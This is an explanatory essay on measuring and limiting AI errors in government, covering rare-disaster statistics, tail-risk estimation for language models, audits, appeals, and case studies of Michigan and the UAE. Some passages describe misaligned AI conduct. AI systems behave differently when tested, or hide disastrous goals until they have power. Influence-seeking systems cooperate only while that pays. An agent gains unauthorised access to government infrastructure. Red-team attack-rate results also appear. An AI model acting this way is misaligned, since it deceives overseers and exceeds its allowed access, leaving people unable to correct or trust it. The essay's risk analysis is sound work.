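However, reducing the number of errors does not proportionally protect the agency from people who look for them. Suppose a better system removes 990 of 1,000 equally common exploitable errors. The loss from errors that occur by chance falls by 99%, but someone who searches for errors needs to find only one of the remaining ten and can use it as often as before.

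Newer evidence from outside Go points the same way. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Further training cut successful attacks on the software's main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point and used it in most of its successful attacks. New versions of a language model do not always resist attack better than the last one either. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the success rate of attacks fell from 5.76% to 2.72% between two models and then rose to 8.19% with the next minor release.

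A stronger system is also likely to be given more work. If finding an error takes ten times as much effort, but the system decides ten times as many claims and the same share of them is open to the error, the search still yields as much for the effort as before.

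## Rare errors that cannot be undone

The benefits agency can reverse most of its mistakes, but some mistakes elsewhere in government cannot be undone. Suppose the same government lets an AI system run the electricity grid, and the system makes 10 million decisions a year. Most of its mistakes waste a little power. But one decision in 10 million, on average, causes a blackout by destroying equipment that takes years to replace, and no later decision can make up for that.

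Let p be the chance that a single decision causes such a disaster. If n decisions are independent, all of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 10 million and n is 10 million, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 63%. The grid averages one disaster a year, but 37% of years have none and 26% have two or more.

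| Chance of disaster per decision | Chance of at least one in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.995% | practically certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 9.5% |

Multiplying n by p is a good shortcut when the result is small, as in the 1% at the bottom of the table. At higher risks it overstates the chance, giving 100% instead of 63% for the second row.

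Real decisions don't all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, in which each decision has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

As long as each decision's risk is small, the chance of a disaster depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks. If only 1,000 of the grid's 10 million yearly decisions are dangerous, each with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the yearly chance is again 63%. The government could remove the whole risk by leaving those 1,000 decisions to engineers, but only if it knew which ones they were.

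### What a clean test can show

Before handing over the grid, the government might run the system through a million simulated decisions and see no disaster. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^1,000,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, n tests without a failure leave an upper limit on the failure rate of about

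3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

At a rate of 3 in a million, the grid's 10 million decisions would cause 30 disasters on average. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 10 million, the government would need 30 million clean tests, and the grid could still have a 63% chance of disaster in its first year. Limiting that chance to 1% would take about 3 billion clean tests.

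The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. A million clean tests are 90% likely if the rate is one in 10 million and 99.9% likely if it is one in a billion, so they hardly help tell those two rates apart.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how far clean tests should shift the odds between a given rate of harmful answers and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 458 clean tests cut the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor of ten. If it is one in 1,000, 520 clean tests cut the odds by only about a quarter. If it is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests won't halve them. Kaur concludes that current tests are good enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. By the same calculation, a million clean tests of the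 grid would shift the odds between one disaster in 10 million decisions and one in 20 million by about 5%.

These calculations assume that testers notice a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before being reassured that it found none. The usual formula also gives every run the same chance of failing, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as a simple approach. If the grid simulation contains no severe storms, a million tests without a failure are no evidence of how the system would act during a severe storm. A system may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

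Testing can miss whole kinds of failure as well. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 decisions, and its developers repair every kind of failure that turns up in a million tests. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, the tests will reveal about 632 of them, and the repairs will remove 63% of failures. If there are a million, the tests will reveal only about 1,000, and the repairs will remove 0.1%.

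*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing. Testers calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure, update it as results come in, and release the system once the limit is low enough. The true chance falls towards zero as testing continues, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take. For any number of tests, there could be a system that fails in a new way on almost every run, so the limit has to depend on the results.

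### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. Most of this work concerns how often language models give a harmful answer or produce a particular word. Small differences in these rates matter when a model handles many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of queries, and that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in how many failures they produce.

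The simplest method is to ask the same thing many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

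Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the change. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered model once in ten. Each harmful answer is then about 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, so it counts as one thousandth of an answer. If they sample the altered model 500 times, about 50 answers will be harmful. Together these count as 0.05 of an answer, and 0.05 in 500 is one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time.

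In tests, importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on wording. One model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. After another AI rephrased the question 25 times, the chance for one version was 19%. So even an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another.

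An earlier paper, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), covered much lower probabilities in much simpler models. It tested methods for estimating how often very small language models would choose a particular next word, for words with chances between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best when Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against more than 4 billion runs.

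They also tried a method that doesn't need to find any failures. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare word. This was less accurate, but it might still work when failures are too hard to find. They tested both methods only on single-word outputs, using inputs whose words were chosen randomly and independently.

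When importance sampling finds no failures, it estimates the failure rate as zero, which may be far too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that if an underestimate was much worse than an overestimate, a method that tended to overestimate could be better than a less biased one. For a power grid, overestimating the failure rate is probably less harmful than underestimating it.

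In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to make the rare event common, again correcting for the change. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting where results were easiest to check, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. If the estimated chance of disaster is one in a billion and the true chance is 16 times higher, the grid's yearly risk is 15% instead of 1%.

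Jones and colleagues instead measured how close the model came to failing and extrapolated from that. For each query, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. Their statistical model writes that highest probability as a power of ten (one in a million is 10⁻⁶) and assumes that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. The first two rows below are invented measurements, in which the exponent goes from −6 to −4, and the other rows are calculated from them.

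| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The researchers fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in a test set. They tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate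 but lower than the chance that it would produce harmful instructions in general.

The method assumes that the queries in the test and in real use come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues tested it only up to about a thousandfold increase in scale. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that it could fail badly. On real user prompts labelled "toxic", it underestimated the highest chance of an offensive opening word for all eleven models they tested. They say this can happen if the highest risks grow faster than the trend, or if real use includes a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test. They then trained models to make the forecast accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks.

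*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI method that simulates real use also loses resolution when events are rare enough. All of these methods estimate the rate of a predefined failure, usually within a single answer. A grid disaster might take hundreds of steps that each look harmless, so the published results are only weak evidence that anyone could measure its probability.

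### When a few losses make up the total

Even a well-measured failure rate does not measure how much harm each failure does. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few rare cases make up most of the total. Suppose the grid's AI causes three kinds of loss.

| Loss | Chance per decision | How often | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 times a year | €1 |
| €1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 times a year | €1 |
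| €10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | once a century | €10 |

The true average loss is €12 per decision, but an average taken over the first ten years will be either far too low or far too high. There is a 90% chance that the largest loss won't happen in that time, in which case the recorded average will be about €2. If it happens once, the recorded average will be about €102.

The minister can't solve this problem by pointing to ten years without a disaster. Ten years amount to 100 million decisions, so by the rule of three, the rate of €10 billion losses could still be as high as 3 in 100 million, which would add €300 to the average loss per decision. The average loss could therefore be anywhere from €2 to €302.

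The problem is worse if there is no obvious largest loss. Suppose losses of €100 cost an average of €1 per decision, and each tenfold increase in size makes losses only five times as rare. Losses of €1,000 then add €2 to the average, losses of €10,000 add €4, and losses of €100,000 add €8. Each new size adds more than all the smaller ones together, so the average has no limit. If each tenfold increase instead makes losses 20 times as rare, the contributions are €1, 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the average approaches €2.

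Real losses always have a limit, which is at most the value of everything the system could destroy. In the first case, that limit almost entirely determines the average loss. The government would learn more about it from an engineer who knows how much damage the worst blackout would do than from another decade of ordinary decisions.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which such losses cannot occur. He called a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is low-stakes only if, among other things, the system cannot quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

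The system receives a sequence of T inputs and makes a decision about each. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the most that any single decision can cost compared with the alternatives, assuming that every later decision is good. Let k be the delay in retraining, counted in decisions, so that the system can learn from a decision before it makes the one k places later. The target is a total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, of order

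ρk√T

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, which the examples below set to 1. If no payment decision at the benefits agency can cost more than €100, and the system learns from each decision before making the next, its loss over 10 million payments is about €316,000, or 3 cents per payment. The average loss falls because the system keeps learning, even if every error is a loss. The total of random errors also grows with the square root of their number, but that happens because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other.

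An agency that retrains once a week has a delay of about 192,000 payments. The formula then gives €61 billion for the year, but the agency could lose at most €1 billion, so the formula offers no protection. Treating each week's payments as one large decision gives a better result. Each week can cost at most about €19 million, and 52 such decisions give a loss of about €139 million, or 14% of the maximum. After ten years the share is about 4%. For the grid, where one decision can cost €10 billion, no realistic number of decisions would make the formula useful.

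Christiano's argument for the target has several steps. The first splits the total loss into separate losses from each decision. Let U₁(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system makes decision y first and an aligned system (one that does what people want) takes over afterwards. U₂(y) is the same for the second decision, given the first one the system actually made. With only two decisions, y₁ and y₂, and the aligned choices a₁ and a₂, the total loss is

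U₁(a₁) − U₂(y₂)

Now U₁(y₁) equals U₂(a₂), because both describe the system's first decision followed by an aligned one. The total loss is therefore

[U₁(a₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(a₂) − U₂(y₂)]

Longer sequences work the same way. This step follows from the definitions, so it holds for any kind of AI system.

The second step is about learning. After each decision, training adjusts the system slightly in the direction that would have reduced its loss. A standard theorem gives the target if the aligned system used for comparison stays fixed and the loss is a convex function of the system's settings, like a bowl in which every downhill path leads to the bottom. Christiano writes out the case where k is 1 and regards longer delays as essentially the same.

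The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so for the systems a government would use, the argument rests on judgement. Christiano points out that if training can't find the best possible network, that limits aligned and misaligned systems alike. It is therefore enough to do about as well as the best system training can find, provided an aligned system isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one. He considers this plausible and consistent with the experiments he knows of, but says he would change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

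The proof also assumes that somebody can calculate the true value of each decision. Christiano accepts that nobody can, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear. He chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate this problem. If the system can safely learn from its mistakes, the main remaining difficulty is giving it a good objective.

One later reader of his proposal thinks existing training methods have largely solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. The experiments on wrong labels are a reason to doubt this. When most labels shared the same mistake, the most capable model learned it best, and retraining on more such labels would not have helped.

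Christiano himself warns that low stakes don't make a system safe. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in small steps over thousands of days, people might not understand what the steps add up to, and matters could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". If Robodebt had used an AI system that was retrained every week to recover more money, each false debt would have been small compared with the budget, but each retraining would have taught the system to raise more false debts.

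An error that is low-stakes for a government can be disastrous for the person it affects. The low-stakes setting concerns the total effect of errors, so it doesn't protect a family that loses its home because the agency wrongly stopped its benefit.

An agency can apply this idea even if nobody understands how the AI reaches its decisions. It only needs to find out about the system's surroundings, such as the most that one payment could cost or how soon the agency could retrain the software.

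### Whether reflection would prevent a disaster

Readers of Davis's dialogue discussed how many errors a powerful AI could make before it killed everyone. One argued that if each action had its own independent chance of error, the AI would need nearly 100% accuracy for people to survive for long. But this reader expected such an AI to reflect on its goals and beliefs, which would make its errors dependent on one another. A person who suddenly felt that killing everyone was right would wonder why this decision was so unlike their others, and look for a mistake. The reader would be more afraid of an AI that couldn't reflect.

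The claim about accuracy is right only if most errors are fatal. To keep the chance of a disaster below 1% over 10 million independent decisions, the rate of *fatal* errors must be below about one in a billion. If one error in a million is fatal, the system can meet that standard while getting one decision in 1,000 wrong, but if one error in 100 is fatal, it can get only one decision in 10 million wrong. The share of errors that are fatal depends largely on what the system has the power to do, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the danger.

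Reflection could help with fatal acts that are out of character. If the system reviews each decision and catches 99% of such acts, the grid's yearly chance of disaster falls from 63% to 1%. But this assumes that whatever caused the error doesn't also affect the review.

The evidence from current systems is mixed. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, earlier mistakes did not cause further ones in models that reasoned before answering. But in the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study, teams of agents usually didn't act on evidence of their errors. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning didn't seem to make errors more consistent either. A future system might reflect far better, and the reader was describing one that does, but nobody can test such a system yet.

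A deeper problem is that reflection makes a system's decisions more consistent with its goal, whatever the goal is. Suppose the benefits agency's AI has learned to keep spending down, but still pays some unusual claims that it could easily refuse. A review for inconsistent decisions would flag these generous ones, and correcting them would make the system more coherent but worse for claimants. Similarly, a powerful AI with a mistaken goal might conclude that its occasional acts of restraint were errors.

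The risk would then come from a single event, when the system forms its goal, and would no longer grow with the number of decisions. The table compares the risk from independent errors with a 1% chance that a system settles on a goal that leads to disaster.

| Decisions | Independent errors, 1 in 10 million each | 1% chance of a disastrous goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 1% |
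| 100 million | 99.995% | 1% |

The reflective system looks much safer in the long run, but its risk is harder to measure. Each clean test of the first system is evidence about its risk. But if the reflective system would act on its goal only when it had the power to succeed, even a million clean tests before then would provide almost no evidence about that goal. The reader who made the argument recognised that it changes the question, and suggested asking how many errors, and how large, people can tolerate while a system's goals are forming.

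The 1% figure also depends on the goal staying the same once it has formed. A system that behaves well for years might meet a problem so unfamiliar that its reasoning goes wrong and never recovers. Or it might design a more advanced successor, with goals that could themselves be bad. If each of 20 generations has an independent 1% chance of settling on a disastrous goal, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

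## Audits, appeals and staged introduction

Suppose the benefits agency gets 0.5% of its 10 million yearly decisions wrong, or 50,000. If 20% of the people affected appeal and 60% of them win, appeals correct 6,000 decisions and leave 44,000 wrong.

Many wrong decisions stay in force until somebody changes them. Suppose the agency makes 50,000 errors a year, all of which last until they are corrected, and appeals correct the same share of outstanding errors each year.

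| Affected people who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Wrong after 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 44,000 | 173,000 | 367,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 41,000 | 143,000 | 228,000 |
| 60% | 60% | 32,000 | 79,000 | 89,000 |
| 60% | 90% | 23,000 | 42,000 | 43,000 |

The agency makes new errors at the same rate in every row, but the final backlog is more than eight times as large in the first row as in the last. The first row is optimistic because it assumes people can still appeal years later. If a deadline stops them, the backlog grows by 44,000 errors every year without limit.

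Real appeal rates can be lower than 20%. In Medicare Advantage, private companies provide US public health insurance, mostly to older people. In 2023 they denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the companies reversed 81.7% of those at least in part, so appeals changed fewer than one denial in ten. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the high success rate doesn't show that most of the unappealed denials were wrong. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, that would be about 565,000 denials, compared with about 306,000 that appeals reversed.

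Appeals also correct errors in one direction only, because people rarely complain about being paid too much. If half of the agency's 50,000 errors are overpayments of €100 and half are underpayments of €100, the net error is zero. At the rates in the first row, appeals correct 3,000 underpayments and no overpayments, which leaves the agency €300,000 over budget even though more households now receive the right amount.

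### What an accuracy figure can hide

Suppose another system gets 30% of decisions wrong for 1% of claimants, perhaps those with foreign payslips, and gets every other decision right. It makes 30,000 wrong decisions in 10 million, so it is 99.7% accurate and looks better than the system above. If each decision concerns a different person, all 30,000 people wronged belong to one small group.

A random audit of 1,500 files would include about 15 from that group, of which four or five would be wrong. An auditor who only counts errors will correctly report an accuracy of about 99.7%. If she also checks whose files they were, she will see that the errors all fall in that group, but she can do that only if the files record what its members have in common.

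Fifteen files are also too few to measure the group's error rate precisely. Four errors in 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 8% and 55%. If the true rate were 5%, nearly half of such audits would find no errors in the group.

The auditor can fix this by sampling each group separately. With 300 files from the small group and 1,200 from everyone else, she can estimate the small group's error rate to within about five percentage points. To estimate the overall error rate, she must then weight the results by the size of each group. Without weighting, the 90 or so errors in 1,500 files would give an overall rate of 6%, which is 20 times the true figure.

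An agency can test a group for errors only if someone has thought of that group. Few people would have listed "families in Northern Ireland who fly home through Dublin" before HMRC suspended their child benefit. The agency also cannot test every group it can think of. With 300 files for each of 200 groups, it would have to check 60,000 files, and about ten groups would look unusual by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A sensible compromise is to sample the groups most at risk, look for clusters in complaints, and check any suspicious result on a fresh sample.

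The auditor also needs independent data. If the software used an out-of-date income table and she checks its payments against the same table, she will miss the error. She has to get the figures from payslips, employers or claimants. She should also work out the correct payment before she sees the system's answer, which might otherwise influence hers.

Auditors miss errors too, and an agency can estimate how many by adding files with known errors to the audit. If the auditors catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 90 real ones, the sample probably contains about 150 real errors. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

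### Starting small and keeping mistakes reversible

An agency can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by giving the system few cases at first. Suppose the system wrongs 0.3% of the people whose cases it decides, and the agency needs three months of complaints and audits to notice. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a month for those three months, it wrongs 90 people. If it makes 10,000 in the first month, 100,000 in the second and the full monthly caseload of 833,000 in the third, it wrongs about 2,800.

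The early cases should be a random sample, because results on easy claims are a poor guide to how the system will handle hard ones. Results from one version are also a poor guide to how a version with different data or fewer checks will perform.

For actions that are hard to reverse, the agency can require a delay or an official's approval. Suppose the system recommends stopping 10,000 benefits of €500 a month, and the agency keeps paying for one month while people respond. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the delay protects 500 households and costs €4.75 million in payments to people who aren't entitled, or €9,500 per protected household. If 60% are wrong, roughly as in the UK suspensions, it protects 6,000 households for €333 each. The delay is better value when the system is less accurate, so an agency that doesn't yet know its error rate has a good reason to start with one.

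| Measure | Errors it deals with best | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Random or systematic errors that visibly hurt someone | Overpayments, and harm to people who can't contest it |
| Random audit | Bias across all claims | Bias against small groups, rare disasters |
| Sampling by group | Bias against a known group | Bias against a group nobody thought of |
| Independent data | Errors shared by the system and its records | Misread rules, if the auditor misreads them too |
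| Staged introduction | Systematic and shared errors that show up quickly | Slow compounding, and errors people learn to exploit later |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Rare, severe errors of a kind people foresaw | Harm made up of many small, permitted actions |

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It identified more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93% of them were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

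With an error rate that high, a simple audit would have exposed the problem. In a random sample of ten cases, about nine would have been wrong, and the chance of finding all ten right would have been about three in a trillion. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the conclusions of the $52 million system, and that the system had imposed large fines automatically.

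The accused had little chance to correct the findings either. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), a federal appeals court described how the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer had reason to check. The system treated anyone who didn't answer in time as having committed fraud.

IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that a fuller state count had found errors in 85% of about 40,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, and in 44% of about 22,600 cases where staff had played some part. Having a person somewhere in the process was therefore a poor safeguard, although it may have helped. The staff may also have had different kinds of cases.

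According to University of Michigan (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that more than 3,000 people were to receive money after over eight years of litigation. That is about 8% of those wrongly accused. State of Michigan (2022) notes that a 2019 court ruling had reduced the number who qualified. The others may still have received something, because the state had also reversed findings after its own review.

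### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a two-year plan to move half of its federal government to AI agents. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office. The government promised to introduce them in phases and to assess their performance before using them more widely. But it also said it would judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopted the technology, which gives them a reason to cut the early phases short.

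The first four agents, launched in May, have more modest jobs. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) lists tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for human staff.

In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. From March 2027 the public will also be able to use government services through Mira, an AI assistant. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, now describes the target as "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures.

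The UAE aims to use agentic AI in half of its government operations. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists. If a service counts once an agent drafts letters for an official to sign, the government could meet its target without letting AI make many decisions alone.

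The strategy also aims to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. A service that is already 99.5% accurate can't become 90% more accurate, so perhaps the aim is to remove 90% of errors. At the benefits agency, that would mean 5,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 50,000. Checking such a claim would require counting errors both before and after the change.

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, said in October that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and other AI systems audit the agents continuously. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, officials mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. The government isn't considering the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too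 high. Al Olama also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect a person's livelihood.

According to Gulf News, the audits are meant to catch agents that exceed their authority, and the control tower should help auditors do this. But an agent that pays someone €40 too little is still acting within its authority. To catch that error, the auditors would have to compare the agent's decisions with correct ones, and the minister's public remarks don't make clear whether they do.

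The value of the red line depends on where the government draws it. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task. It is low-risk for most people, but someone about to start a job abroad could lose their livelihood over a wrong refusal unless an official can reverse it within days. Tax auditing raises a similar difficulty, because even an agent that only picks accounts for officials to examine affects whom they investigate.

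People also need a way to challenge a decision. The UAE's federal data protection law gives them a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024). But Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025) lists government data and government authorities among the law's exemptions, so a resident would probably need another legal route to contest a federal AI agent's decision.

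Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the UAE's plan reckless. They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to trace, and that citizens have to prove their innocence. In their hypothetical example, an agent freezes a single mother's childcare benefits, and she goes from one automated appeal system to another without reaching a person. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* adds that the country has no democratic checks and limited press freedom. The press, parliament and courts helped expose the errors in Australia and the UK, so the weakness of these institutions in the UAE would matter even if the technical safeguards were good.

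Al Olama would say that freezing someone's benefits crosses the red line. If the government enforces that rule broadly, the plan avoids many of the critics' worst examples but covers few of the decisions people care about most.

Slow human decisions also do harm. In Wisconsin, a state department used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and others need before they can work. The department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, an increase worth an estimated $54 million in extra wages, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Beeck Center. The figures don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

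### Reviewers with the same faults

No agency can have people check 10 million decisions, so most reviewers are likely to be AI systems too. If a second system reviews all the benefits agency's decisions and catches 90% of the 50,000 errors, 5,000 remain. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the two systems share, and the reviewer catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 27,500 remain. Different models often make the same mistakes, and a wrong decision that both systems agree on will appear in the log as having passed review.

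People can find out how many errors the automated review misses by checking a small random sample of its decisions. In this example, the reviewed decisions contain 2.75 errors per 1,000, so an audit of 10,000 files would find about 27. It would find about five if the reviewer were really catching 90% of errors.

The people who check also need records they can trust. Evin McMullen, who runs an identity technology company and so has a commercial interest, argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that governments need audit records independent of an agent's supplier. She gives an example from Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to infrastructure behind a government statistics portal. The agency responsible learned of it from OpenAI in September.

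### When nobody can take over

Finding a fault does little good if the agency can't work without the faulty system. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help it review 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to the Beeck Center. If the staff had to review every claim without the models, each person would have about three seconds per claim.

If the benefits agency has replaced its 1,000 officials, it could cope with a short breakdown by paying everyone the same amount as last month. New claimants would get nothing, and the errors in last month's payments would continue. For a longer breakdown, it would need people who can decide claims. Fifty officials could handle 500,000 payments a year, or 5% of the total, which isn't enough to replace the system. But if the agency gave them a random 5% of cases to decide without the AI, they would keep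 their skills and could train others. Auditors could also use their decisions as an independent check on the system's.

Agencies usually plan to borrow staff from one another in an emergency, which works if their systems fail at different times. Suppose 20 agencies each lose their systems on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more coincide about once in 15 years. If the failures all come from one shared component, all 20 agencies fail together about once in three years. The UAE's FedAI platform will give federal bodies a single point of access to various models, so one faulty model needn't affect all of them, but a fault in the access point might.

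Christiano describes an extreme version in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He imagines that society hands more and more work to AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that gains them more of it. Eventually people could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many systems fail together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster puts a few systems into situations unlike their training, and their failures create unfamiliar situations for other systems, which fail too. Those that seek influence then no longer have a reason to cooperate.

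He adds that successful correction may be a problem, because people who fix every small failure promptly may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to prepare for a large one.

The part about influence-seeking is the most disputed. Ordinary faults could also cascade from one system to another, but people could presumably repair the systems afterwards if nothing resisted the repairs. There have also been medium-sized warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Power companies and banks already keep backups for rare emergencies, and governments could require the same of agencies that use AI. But fallback staff look like a waste of money in any year without an emergency, so a ministry that wants savings will be tempted to cut them first.

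Recovery could also become harder without any sudden failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An official can refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. If AI systems do her job, that check disappears. If they also produce most of the wealth, the state depends less on its citizens' taxes. Each step may look like an improvement, but by the time people want to reverse the process, they may have lost the influence to do so.

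One objection is that citizens would still have votes and laws, and could use AI to understand what was happening and organise against it. If AI systems reliably did what their users asked, people could also ask them how to keep control. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that competition would push companies and states to hand over control even if most people didn't want them to.

The argument may also overrate human officials. Officials ran both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit recoveries for years, although people also eventually stopped them. It is hard to estimate how much protection a state would lose by replacing its officials, since no country has replaced most of them.

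A court that finds an agency's automated rule unlawful can order the agency to stop using it. But if nobody at the agency knows how to decide a claim without the system, the judge will have to choose between letting unlawful payments continue and stopping payments altogether.
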